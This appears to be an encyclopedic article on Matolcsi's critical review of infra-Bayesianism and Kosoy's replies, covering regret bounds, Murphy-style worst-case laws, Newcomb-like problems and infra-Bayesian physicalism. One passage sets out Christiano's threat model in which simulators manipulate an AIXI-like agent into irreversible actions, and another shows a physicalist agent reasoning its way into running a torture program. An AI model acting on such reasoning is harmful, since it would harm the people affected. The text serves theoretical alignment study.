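# David Matolcsi's "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" (2023) and Vanessa Kosoy's replies

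## Infra-Bayesianism and the review of 2023

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act well in a world too complicated for it to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people want), developed it with Alexander Appel, and they began publishing it in a series of posts in August 2020. David Matolcsi posted *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* on the forum LessWrong on 28 February 2023. Matolcsi has a background in pure mathematics and had spent three and a half months on the theory, with Kosoy as mentor, in SERI MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research. He wrote for people who, like him half a year earlier, were thinking of applying to Kosoy and knew almost nothing about the subject. He did not claim to have mastered the theory, and he reported that, by Kosoy's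 count, three people in the world fully understood the founding posts.

Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesianism takes up worthwhile questions but has produced few results. He considered its physicalist version, in which value depends on the computations that the universe runs, a failed framework because an agent built on it cannot count any computation as bad. He also doubted that a better theory of ideal agents would help anyone align the AI systems that people will actually build.

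On the same day he posted a technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, with the definitions and small examples. On 26 April 2023 he added *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a shorter post on the objection about bad computations. The same evening he posted *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, because John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had publicly asked for one.

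### Regret, learnability and traps

The theory starts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and seeing the results. In the model that Matolcsi uses in *Performance guarantees*, the agent picks an action each turn from a finite list, the environment returns an observation from another finite list, and the agent incurs a loss that depends on both. We take the loss to be a number between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each next observation for every history and next action. A policy gives the probability of each next action after every history.

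Life has no fixed end in this model, so without weights the losses could add up to infinity. If ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the losses turn by turn, the lifetime loss is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent effectively lives and the less it costs to spend time exploring. At γ = 0.999 the first thousand turns carry about 63% of the total weight; at γ = 0.999999 they carry about 0.1%.

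Write L(π, e) for the lifetime loss that policy π can expect in environment e. The regret of the policy in that environment is

R(π, e) = L(π, e) − min L(π*, e)

where the minimum runs over all policies π*. Regret is the price of not having known the environment from the start.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it can consider, and it needs one way of behaving that does well in all of them. The class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ tends to 1. For example, environments made up of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds form a learnable class. The agent keeps trying every machine, but less and less often, and otherwise plays the one that has paid best so far.

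A class of just two environments can be unlearnable. Suppose that in environment E the first move X leads to Heaven, where every loss is 0, and any other first move leads to Hell, where every loss is 1. Environment F is the reverse. A policy that opens with X with probability p has regret 1 − p in E and p in F. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least ½ in one of the two environments. This holds for every γ, because the first move settles all later losses before the agent has learned anything. Such a move is a trap, meaning an action with irreversible consequences that the agent cannot learn about without taking it. The real world is full of traps, most obviously death, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do about them. Kosoy and Appel did not design infra-Bayesianism to handle traps. Matolcsi thinks they are a very serious problem, but he sets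 them aside and looks only at learnable classes.

### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known model of an ideal agent. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. AIXI then updates on what it observes and takes the actions that minimize its expected loss. Nobody could run AIXI, because no program can compute its prior. Matolcsi does not mind this, since an ideal agent is meant to show what ideal behaviour looks like.

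Matolcsi and Kosoy both object that AIXI's enormous hypothesis class still leaves out the worlds that matter. A world that contains AIXI is not computable, so AIXI does not consider it. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Kosoy (2020) argue more generally that if the environment is computationally more complex than the learner, no hypothesis the learner can easily compute will describe the environment perfectly. The true environment is then non-realizable, meaning that it is outside the hypothesis class, and low regret on the class guarantees nothing about the learner's performance in it. Kosoy gave another reason when Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed her for the podcast AXRP. An agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite, so no such model can exist.

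A missing hypothesis does more harm in some cases than in others. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a forecaster who believes that a coin has some fixed, unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, the forecaster gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the forecast settles at ½, which is wrong but about as good as the hypothesis class allows. The forecaster does worse if each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the eight tails, the forecaster has seen 5 heads in 15 flips and gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65%, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the forecaster favours the outcome that is about to stop by nearly two to one, and more data does not correct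 the error.

A reader of Gelb's post argued that a learner need not be able to compute its hypotheses, and gave two functions on networks as an example. One gives the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are infeasible to compute on large networks, but a learner that only has to find out which of the two it is facing can ask about a network with every possible link, where the first function returns the number of nodes and the second returns 1. Another commenter accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, because they found it extremely implausible that any class which people can specify in practice, and which a learner can feasibly learn, contains an exact description of the real universe. This objection seems right, since the example works only because someone already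 knew there were just two candidates.

### Laws and Murphy

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy imagines a world that is an endless sequence of bits, and a hypothesis that fixes every second bit at 0 and leaves the rest open. No single probability distribution expresses this, because a distribution also assigns probabilities to the remaining bits. The set of all distributions under which every second bit is certainly 0 does express it. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Requiring convexity does no harm here, since adding the averages never makes the worst case worse.

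Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, which makes definite predictions even about bits the agent knows nothing about. She added that any distribution an agent can work with is computationally simple, so Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Decision theorists and mathematical economists already used sets of probabilities under the name of imprecise probability, and Kosoy describes the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as the link to reinforcement learning.

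In infra-Bayesianism the hypotheses are laws, which the early posts call belief functions. A law assigns a credal set to each action (and, in the general case, to each hidden state of the world), and the probabilities of what happens next must come from that set. Within the set anything may happen. To compare policies the agent imagines an adversary, Murphy, who knows its whole policy and picks from the permitted set each turn so as to make its lifetime loss as large as possible. Murphy is not short-sighted: he may go easy on the agent for a while if that teaches it a wrong lesson which he can exploit later. Let L(π, Θ) be the expected loss of policy π when Murphy does his worst within the law Θ. The best policy for Θ is the one that makes this worst-case loss smallest, and regret keeps its old form:

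R(π, Θ) = L(π, Θ) − min L(π*, Θ)

The definition of learnability also carries over, with laws replacing environments. If the agent has learned a class of laws and the real environment obeys one of them, then in the long run the agent loses no more than the lowest worst-case loss achievable under that law, however strange the environment is otherwise.

Matolcsi gives a small example in *Performance guarantees*. There are two actions, X and Y, and three possible observations. The law is that after X, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31%, and that after Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. Suppose observation 1 gives a loss of 1 and the others give none. If the agent plays X, Murphy can raise the probability of observation 1 to at most 31%, for an expected loss of 0.31. If the agent plays Y, Murphy can make observation 1 certain, for a loss of 1, because observations 2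 and 3 are still equally likely when both have probability zero. So the agent plays X. If only observation 2 gave a loss of 1, the agent would play Y, because Murphy could raise the expected loss to 0.83 after X but only to 0.5 after Y.

A Bayesian would have to fill in the gap with some average probability for observation 1 after Y. If that number were below 17%, the Bayesian would play Y and might do very well or very badly. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up the chance of doing very well in exchange for a ceiling on its loss, though this is only a ceiling. If the real probability after X is 20%, the agent loses 0.2 a turn. Murphy is a device for calculating guarantees, and using it does not require believing that the world is hostile.

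Gelb gives an example in which the caution helps. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes, and asks one of them. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the other player may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to gain five cents a round and accepts. But the chance that he would answer both questions correctly is only ¼, and whenever he would get one wrong, Omega asks that one. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1). An infra-Bayesian whose credal set leaves Omega's choice of question open sees that every way of betting has a negative worst case, and refuses. Bob could avoid the loss only by supposing that his bets influence the true answers, which Gelb finds an odd thing to have to believe.

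Credal sets are enough to follow the dispute, though the full theory uses more complicated objects. Appel and Kosoy found that an agent using only sets of distributions cannot update on evidence and still stick to the plan it would have made beforehand. It must also track how well it would have done in the cases that did not happen. Much of the formalism that newcomers find hard comes from this addition.

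### Kosoy's case and Matolcsi's

Kosoy thinks that agents in the real world normally face non-realizability, and that nearly all theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes it away. She argues that anyone who wants to prove in a mathematical model that an AI system is aligned will have to deal with it. She also regards several other puzzles as instances of non-realizability. An agent that reasons about improving itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, and an agent that faces a good predictor, as in the Newcomb-like problems of decision theory, cannot predict the predictor.

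Matolcsi accepts nearly all of that. He agrees that no agent will have the true state of the world among its hypotheses, and he thinks infra-Bayesianism improves on the classical theory in this respect, though he cannot tell by how much. But the results disappointed him. He found definitions, theory-building and some conjectures, but very rarely a property that could be proved of infra-Bayesian agents and not of AIXI. After seeing the problem statements at the top of the posts and all the formulas below them, he had presumed that the formulas solved a large part of the problems. He does not hold this against Kosoy, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. Still, he thinks a newcomer has little more than Kosoy's hunch to go on. He advises newcomers to choose a problem that seems important, try to build a framework for it, and read Kosoy's work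 when they get stuck, as they most likely will. For people who care about non-realizability in particular, he recommends a shorter period of working alone first. He somewhat regrets not having spent even a few weeks doing this himself.

Kosoy and Matolcsi also disagreed about what counts as a result. In the non-technical explanation, Matolcsi had written that, as far as he knew, the physicalist version had produced no actual results. Kosoy replied in the comments that this was unfair, since the original article contains theorems. Matolcsi partly conceded, but used complex analysis to distinguish internal results from external ones. Cauchy's integral formula is internal because it is about the theory's own objects, while the proof of the prime number theorem is external because people cared about primes before anyone had thought of holomorphic functions. He said in early 2023 that infra-Bayesianism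 had many internal results but not many external ones, and he counted its treatment of Newcomb's problem as external. Kosoy thought the distinction was much fuzzier. She argued that if the original problem is to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, theorems about infra-Bayesian agents bear on it directly. She could imagine a regret bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would have to be close to general intelligence. In any case, she was comfortable with a programme that has only internal results for a long time. In April 2025, Appel and Kosoy announced a general theory of regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners in *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, though readers waiting for external results may not count it as one.

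## What infra-Bayesian agents are proved to do

Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism to address how an agent behaves in a world outside its hypothesis class, and Matolcsi's complaint that the theory has few results is easiest to judge on that problem. His *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares classical and infra-Bayesian learners on the same examples. He finds the guarantees that anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though still better than the classical ones.

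### A flaw that low regret permits

Suppose action X has a loss of 0, action Y has a loss of 1, and the observations (0 or 1) do not affect the loss. The agent should always play X. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, which are environments like the slot machines above, where the probability of each observation depends only on the current action. One possible policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switches permanently to X the first time the pattern breaks.

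This is a stupid policy, but it has low regret on the whole class. If the observations come from a fair coin, the pattern survives k turns with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the regret is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)

which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. Matolcsi gives the fair coin as the worst case. A coin that shows 0 about 73% of the time is in fact slightly worse, because the pattern starts with a 0, but the regret is still only about 0.021. In a world that really does alternate, the agent plays Y forever and loses 1 every turn, which is the most it can lose. A little noise in the world would not save it either. The policy could tolerate some deviations from strict alternation and still have low regret, because a bandit hardly ever produces a long sequence that even roughly alternates.

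A larger hypothesis class has the same problem with other sequences. Matolcsi's next class consists of finite-state POMDPs (partially observed Markov decision processes), which are machines with finitely many hidden states. Each state shows one observation, and the agent's action sets the odds of the next state. He requires the machines to be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. A two-state machine produces the alternating sequence, so an agent that has learned this class can handle that sequence. But the agent can still fail on the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. Every machine in the class makes a long stretch of this sequence extremely unlikely, so a policy can play Y on it and still have low regret.

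Matolcsi feels that these examples are contrived, since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with an agent with exactly this flaw. But he was looking for provable guarantees, and the examples show that low regret inside the class gives no guarantee outside it.

Beyond low regret, one could require a policy to be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a lower average loss under the agent's prior. If the agent knows that its actions cannot affect what it observes, and some hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability, a Bayes-optimal policy never plays an action that brings a higher loss whatever happens. An agent without that knowledge can fall for false promises. Suppose observation 1 brings a loss of 10 and playing Y still brings a loss of 1. The observations do not depend on the agent's actions, but they spell out in Morse code that playing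 Y until turn 1,000 will bring a thousand turns of 0s. The reward never comes, and the next message promises ten thousand turns of 0s for playing Y until turn 10,000. If the prior strongly favours hypotheses on which such messages are true, the agent keeps complying until about turn 0.18/(1 − γ), when the promised rewards are too far off to matter. The turns up to then carry about a sixth of the total discounted weight of all turns, however close γ is to 1. The hypothesis class contains no traps and is learnable, but it does not include the world of false promises.

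That prior is also contrived, and a simplicity prior like AIXI's may handle environments outside its hypothesis class better than the bandit example suggests. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a predictor with such a prior learns that every second bit is 0, even if the bits in between follow no computable rule. Matolcsi could find no proof that the predictor settles on 80% when every second bit is instead 0 with probability 80%, independently each time, though he guesses that it does. It bothered him that a hard theorem is needed to show that the predictor learns such an obvious regularity.

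### What a partial law adds

For an infra-Bayesian agent, "every second bit is 0" is one of the laws it can consider. It can also consider the law that anything may happen, which is enough to rule out the flawed policy in the first example. When observations carry no loss of their own, a Murphy free to choose them can do no better than to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, which makes an agent using the flawed policy lose 1 every turn. The policy therefore has high regret under this law, so an agent that has learned the class cannot be using it.

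The flaw returns when observations affect the loss. Suppose observation 1 again carries a loss of 10, and each law limits its probability to some interval, the same after X as after Y. If the upper limit is 99% or less, Murphy cannot keep the pattern going, because it needs a 1 every second turn. The flaw then adds at most (1 − γ²)/(1 − 0.99γ²) to the regret, which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. If the limit is above 99%, Murphy could keep the pattern going for a long time, but he can hurt the agent more by showing 1 every time. That gives the agent a loss of about 10 a turn, while the pattern gives it an average of 6, with 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y. So Murphy never exploits the flaw, and the regret stays low under all of these laws.

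Matolcsi's policy would do badly under a law that makes observation 1 rare after X and leaves it unrestricted after Y, because it never tries X while the pattern lasts. An easy repair is to have the agent try X now and then, and follow an ordinary learning rule once the pattern breaks. In an alternating world, the repaired agent will still play Y nearly all the time and lose about 6 a turn when it could lose 5. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the only law of this kind that an alternating world satisfies is the one that allows anything, for which the guaranteed maximum loss is 10 a turn.

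No machine with finitely many states generates the square-free sequence, but a clock with 36 positions can express the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the rest are free. Under this law Murphy can show a 1 on two thirds of the turns, for an average loss of 6.67. If he follows the square-free sequence instead, he shows a 1 on only 6/π² of the turns, or 60.8%, which lowers the average loss by 0.59. But a flawed agent then plays Y and loses 1 more per turn, so its average loss is 0.41 higher overall. The flaw now produces regret under a law in the class, so a policy that has learned the class cannot have it. This is an advantage over classical learning, where a hypothesis that describes only part of the sequence gives no such protection.

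How detailed the law has to be depends on the size of the losses involved. If it fixed only every fourth bit, Murphy would do better by showing 1s on all the free turns (7.5 against 7.08), and the flaw would remain. If observation 1 carried a loss of 20, even the law with fourths and ninths would not be detailed enough, and it would also have to fix every twenty-fifth bit. In general, the good luck that the law leaves unexplained has to be worth less than the mistake the law is supposed to prevent.

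The general theorems establish which classes of laws an agent can learn. The simplest laws are infra-bandits, which give each action a fixed credal set, and every class of them is learnable. Each action has a ceiling, the highest expected loss that Murphy can cause after it. The rule for slot machines works here too. If the action with the best record starts to average more than the lowest ceiling, the agent switches, so Murphy gains nothing by keeping losses low at first. Kosoy also had bounds on how fast the regret shrinks, in a paper that was unpublished when Matolcsi wrote. The *Infra-Bayesianism* page on LessWrong lists her *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* under May 2024.

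Kosoy proved a more general result about infra-POMDPs, which are finite-state machines in which Murphy picks the odds of the next state from a credal set. A class of them is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. This condition excludes traps, because the agent can always return to an earlier state. The theorem doesn't specify which laws to put in the class. It gives a ceiling for every law that the real world obeys, but the ceiling is useless if the only such law in the class is that anything may happen. Matolcsi thinks the hope behind the theory is to find a class small enough for the agent to represent and rich enough that one of its laws comes close to describing any world the agent will meet. He called this a promising direction, but doubted that anyone would get meaningful results about which classes are detailed enough and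 still realistic for an agent smaller than its environment.

A skewed prior can still mislead an infra-Bayesian agent. If the agent gives high weight to laws that force Murphy to keep the promises he makes in Morse code, it will play Y, just as the Bayesian does. Matolcsi thinks a simplicity prior over laws might solve this, but then it might solve the classical problem too.

### The hot stove

The same gap can undo something the agent has already learned. Matolcsi imagines an agent that knows a hot stove always burns its hand but has no model of anything else, so it expects the worst from the rest of the world. When the rain stops, the agent takes this for a trick, since Murphy might allow slightly better weather to get it burned, and it stays away from the stove. Then it finds a coin. The agent values the sunshine and the coin together more than an unburned hand, so Murphy would never allow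 both for the sake of the trick, and no law the agent knows explains what has happened. A policy's actions after such a history hardly affect its regret, even if it touches the stove.

Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because a law that accounted for most of the good luck would restore the guarantee, as one does for the square-free sequence. The best repair he had heard of was to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else costs me at most c on average", for many values of c. These would give the agent an explanation for a run of good luck, but he could not find a way to define the average. A law can require, for instance, at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations violates every law that covers a fixed stretch of time.

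The alternative is to cap the loss over the agent's whole life, weighted by γ. Matolcsi rules this out because testing a law that refers to γ may unavoidably take up a large share of the agent's life. Suppose that, under one such law, the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and from then on turns things to gold. At γ = 0.999 the agent effectively lives for about 1,000 turns and would have to spend 500 of them getting burned to find out. A longer life does not help, since the number of burns grows with it. If the number of burns were fixed, say at 10,000, the share of the agent's life spent on the test would become negligible as γ approached 1.

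Kosoy replied in the comments on *Performance guarantees* that the agent would touch the stove to explore, not to celebrate. On some hypotheses touching the stove is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without exploring. She added that people who experimented with chemicals may also have looked foolish before their work led to fertilizers and medicines. She also thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, because a version of the simplicity prior with limited computing resources almost qualifies, and deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across many domains.

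Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring. He said it had burned its hand many times, which would normally be enough, and lost the guarantee only because of something unrelated, like the weather. He granted that this might be unavoidable but still found it weird.

Kosoy then conceded that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would not do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence, follows the best policy for that hypothesis, and picks another from time to time. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

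Kosoy also looked for a stricter criterion that would exclude the behaviour. She considered requiring the agent to converge on a policy that stays optimal for the true law when a little noise is added to the world, but withdrew the idea in the same comment. Two laws, one stricter than the other, can both be true of the same world, and often no single policy is optimal for both. In her example, observation p carries no loss, observation q a loss of 1, action a no loss and action b a loss of 0.1. Under a law that allows anything to happen, Murphy always shows q, so the agent's policy after seeing p makes no difference. With a little noise, p sometimes appears, and playing b after it adds a needless loss. But under a stricter law on which b brings about p, playing b is right. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never finishes learning that the stove always burns,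 because there may always be some way in which touching it helps. Her reply makes the behaviour look less strange, but it does not supply the guarantee Matolcsi asked for.

### Newcomb-like problems

Matolcsi was much happier with how the theory handles predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor called Omega has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory, which also treats the action as evidence about what Omega did, recommends taking only the opaque one.

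The infra-Bayesian agent also takes one box. In the early version of the theory, Murphy chooses Omega's prediction. Unconstrained, he would predict that a one-boxing agent will take both boxes, and so leave the box empty. The "Nirvana trick" prevents this by giving the agent an infinite reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Murphy then always predicts correctly, so the agent chooses between $1 million and $1,000.

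A commenter on Matolcsi's review asked what this had contributed. The commenter asked why a modeller who wants to ignore the cases with wrong predictions shouldn't simply cross them out, instead of giving them infinite reward so that they are never the worst case. The commenter thought the modeller only got out of the theory what they had put in.

Kosoy replied that nobody needs the trick any more, because the mathematics allows the contradictory cases to vanish. Gelb (2025) works this out in detail in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. Murphy first picks the policy that Omega predicts. As soon as the agent acts against that policy, the branch of events loses all its probability. No other branch gains any, so the total can fall below 1, and Gelb interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. A branch without probability adds nothing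 to the expected loss, so Murphy gains nothing by choosing a prediction that the agent will contradict. This is more or less the crossing-out that the commenter had suggested.

The method gives sensible answers where the standard theories fail. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. If $1 million counts as a loss of 1, an owner who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, and an owner who would refuse expects to lose 0.01. Murphy cannot increase the refuser's loss by predicting payment, because the letter would then come in the 99% of cases without termites, the owner would refuse,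 and those cases would add nothing to the expected loss. So the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, while agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse.

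Kosoy thought that the commenter had missed a more important point. Both standard decision theories assume that the agent already knows how the world works, while she is interested in agents that have to learn it. She said that a classical reinforcement learner can solve the original Newcomb problem when it plays repeatedly, but fails to reach the best reward in Newcomb-like games in general. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. She used "infra-Bayesian learner" to mean any agent that meets the regret criterion, and admitted that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the general class. An agent could reach the optimum by blindly trying out whole policies, but she thought the point was to exploit regularities in the world. The commenter's objection seems fair for a single game, where the modeller has written the predictor into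 the hypothesis. The repeated game is different because the agent has many laws to consider and must learn from experience that it faces a predictor.

Pseudocausality excludes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. Murphy can predict that the agent would take both, which leaves the large box empty and gives the agent no chance to prove him wrong. The agent therefore learns to expect an empty box and $1,000, whatever it would have done with a full one. Gelb defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories all agree with π* is also optimal. This problem fails that definition because an agent that always takes both boxes never sees the large one full, so everything it actually does agrees with an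 optimal policy, yet it gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

Gelb states a theorem for repeated problems that satisfy the condition. As γ tends to 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the lowest loss in the original problem, and policies that are optimal in the model become optimal in the problem. Adding a little noise fixes the transparent version. Suppose Omega fills the large box by mistake with probability ε. The first time this happens, an agent that takes only the full box contradicts Murphy's prediction, and the whole history loses its probability. If Murphy sticks to the wrong prediction, only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability remains after n games. For ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 games and less than 0.01% after 1,000, so with enough games it becomes optimal to take only the full box. Matolcsi had already called the failure relatively minor for this reason.

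Kosoy doubts that agents should succeed in the version without noise. To take one box there, an agent has to keep following a hypothesis after seeing something the hypothesis rules out, but a learning agent has to drop such a hypothesis. She would therefore count a decision problem as fair only if it is pseudocausal. The commenter expects learning agents to solve these problems despite this difficulty. Kosoy suspects there is a theorem showing they cannot, but she does not offer one.

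Kosoy later corrected herself about the physicalist version of the theory (IBP), after her spouse Marcus pointed out a mistake. Pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for IBP, and an IBP agent would take one box in the repeated transparent game even without noise. It can still go wrong in more complicated games. Suppose the agent first presses one of two buttons, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An IBP agent might take both boxes, because it does not regard an agent that pressed the other button as itself and so cannot predict what that agent would do.

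## The objection that an infra-Bayesian physicalist cannot count anything as bad

The agents described so far are not part of the worlds they reason about. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (IBP), Kosoy and Appel (2021) wanted an agent that reasons about the universe as a physicist does and treats itself as part of it. Matolcsi found the questions behind IBP more interesting than non-realizability or Newcomb's problem, and more plausibly relevant to alignment, but he was much harsher about IBP's answer to them.

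### Finding oneself in the universe

AIXI's simplicity prior runs over programs that output AIXI's own observations. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so a program that outputs what AIXI's camera records must also specify where in the universe the camera is and how its pixels depend on the particles. This addition is called the bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel think it probably takes more bits to write down than the laws. The longer the true hypothesis is, the more data AIXI needs to learn it. Matolcsi notes that for a long time, a program that lists the observations so far and then prints zeros forever will be shorter than the true hypothesis.

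In *14*, the second AXRP interview with Kosoy, Filan (2022) asked whether one could simply put up with this. Kosoy replied with an example in which someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and all the pixels go black. One hypothesis is that physics is the same as before, and another is that the fine-structure constant changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss the second hypothesis at once, because the laws of nature do not refer to cameras. But for AIXI, it is only a few bits longer than the first, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of an observation.

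Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found a stranger consequence, which is that the inhabitants of some other, simple universe could manipulate AIXI in order to influence ours. They would simulate AIXI's surroundings and write the simulated observations in a place that is very easy to specify. If their bridge rule is 200 bits shorter than the true one and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long, AIXI starts out considering the simulation 2²⁰⁰ times as likely as the real world. Evidence cannot correct this, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until the simulators choose to depart from reality. They would do that when it will push AIXI into some irreversible action that suits them. Christiano did not expect anyone to build such a system, and Matolcsi agrees. But Matolcsi thinks that a capable AI might take some simulation argument seriously, so it would be good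 to know which ways of reasoning lead to that.

An IBP hypothesis is a joint belief about what the physical universe is like and what every program outputs. The outputs are uncertain because nobody knows the result of a long calculation before doing it. According to the theory, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output changed. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if some program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one), so the chance that the program is not running is at most 30%.

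The agent knows its own source code and can use the same test to look for itself. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as its input. The hypothesis needs no bridge rule, and a law of physics that changes when one particular camera goes black is now very complicated. Kosoy and Appel think hostile simulators could still try to deceive an IBP agent, but would no longer start with an overwhelming advantage.

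The agent's values also have to keep their meaning when its picture of the world changes. Matolcsi imagines an AI that cares about humans and then learns from a chemistry textbook that there are only atoms. Its values might stop meaning anything, or it might maximize diamonds because they were the only valuable thing it managed to describe in terms of atoms. In IBP, the loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output, even after the agent revises its physics. An agent that wants people to be happy wants the universe to run the computations that make up happy people, whether the universe consists of atoms or strings.

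Matolcsi gives IBP credit for this. Kosoy and Appel needed a definition of "the universe runs this program" to make sense of Occam's razor, and he takes it as a good sign that the same definition offers an answer to a seemingly unrelated problem. He is less sure that the hypotheses are as short as one would hope, since they must also include beliefs about the outputs of programs and how these relate to physics. Kosoy replies that any agent needs beliefs about calculations it hasn't done.

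Matolcsi is also uncomfortable with the idea that everything valuable is a computation. An IBP agent would see nothing wrong with simulating a person's life one moment at a time on different computers, a thousand years apart, and to some extent out of order. He doubts that an agent would have a reason to do this. But he thinks most people have even less sympathy for this view of value than he does, and he would not want anyone to build it into an AI that could take over the world.

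### Why the agent cannot object to a program

Under the monotonicity principle, running one more program never increases an IBP agent's loss. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may run neither experience, one of them, or both. For this agent, no outcome can be worse than neither or better than both, so it cannot hate red rooms. Death is always the worst outcome for a selfish IBP agent, and the destruction of everything is the worst outcome for any IBP agent.

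Kosoy explained the reason to Filan. An agent can be certain that a program is running, because the program's output makes a difference to the world, but it can never be certain that a program is not running, because its best description of the world may leave out some finer level of detail. Something below the quantum fields, for example, may encode large numbers of suffering people. The possibility that the program runs therefore always stays in the agent's credal set, and Murphy can choose it. Murphy already has any bad program running, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it, and he leaves out any good program unless the agent makes sure that it runs.

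Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent runs a program in which a person is tortured. With invented numbers, the loss is 0.5 if neither event happens, the torture adds 0.4, and the ice cream subtracts 0.1. By these values the agent should refuse, since the loss is 0.5 with neither event and 0.8 with both. But if the agent refuses, Murphy has the torture running somewhere anyway, which makes the loss 0.9. If it accepts, both events certainly happen and the loss is 0.8, so it accepts.

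The result does not depend on these numbers. Kosoy and Appel proved that the agent evaluates every state of the world by the highest loss that could result from running additional programs. In the example, this is 0.9 in every state without the ice cream and 0.8 in every state with it, so whether the torture is running makes no difference to the agent's evaluation. A Bayesian who assigns probability q to the torture already running somewhere, and the same probability to the ice cream, would refuse for any q below 1, because accepting adds 0.4(1 − q) to the expected loss and subtracts only 0.1(1 − q).

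### The argument without physicalism

In his post of 26 April 2023, Matolcsi reached the same conclusion by a different argument, which he thought showed a problem with infra-Bayesianism in general. He assumed that the badness of torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about anything it has no information on, so it assumes that the insides of quarks are full of copies of every possible torture, including the one it is considering. One more copy then makes almost no difference. The agent also assumes that the quarks contain no copies of the ice cream, because that would be good news, so the ice cream counts in full.

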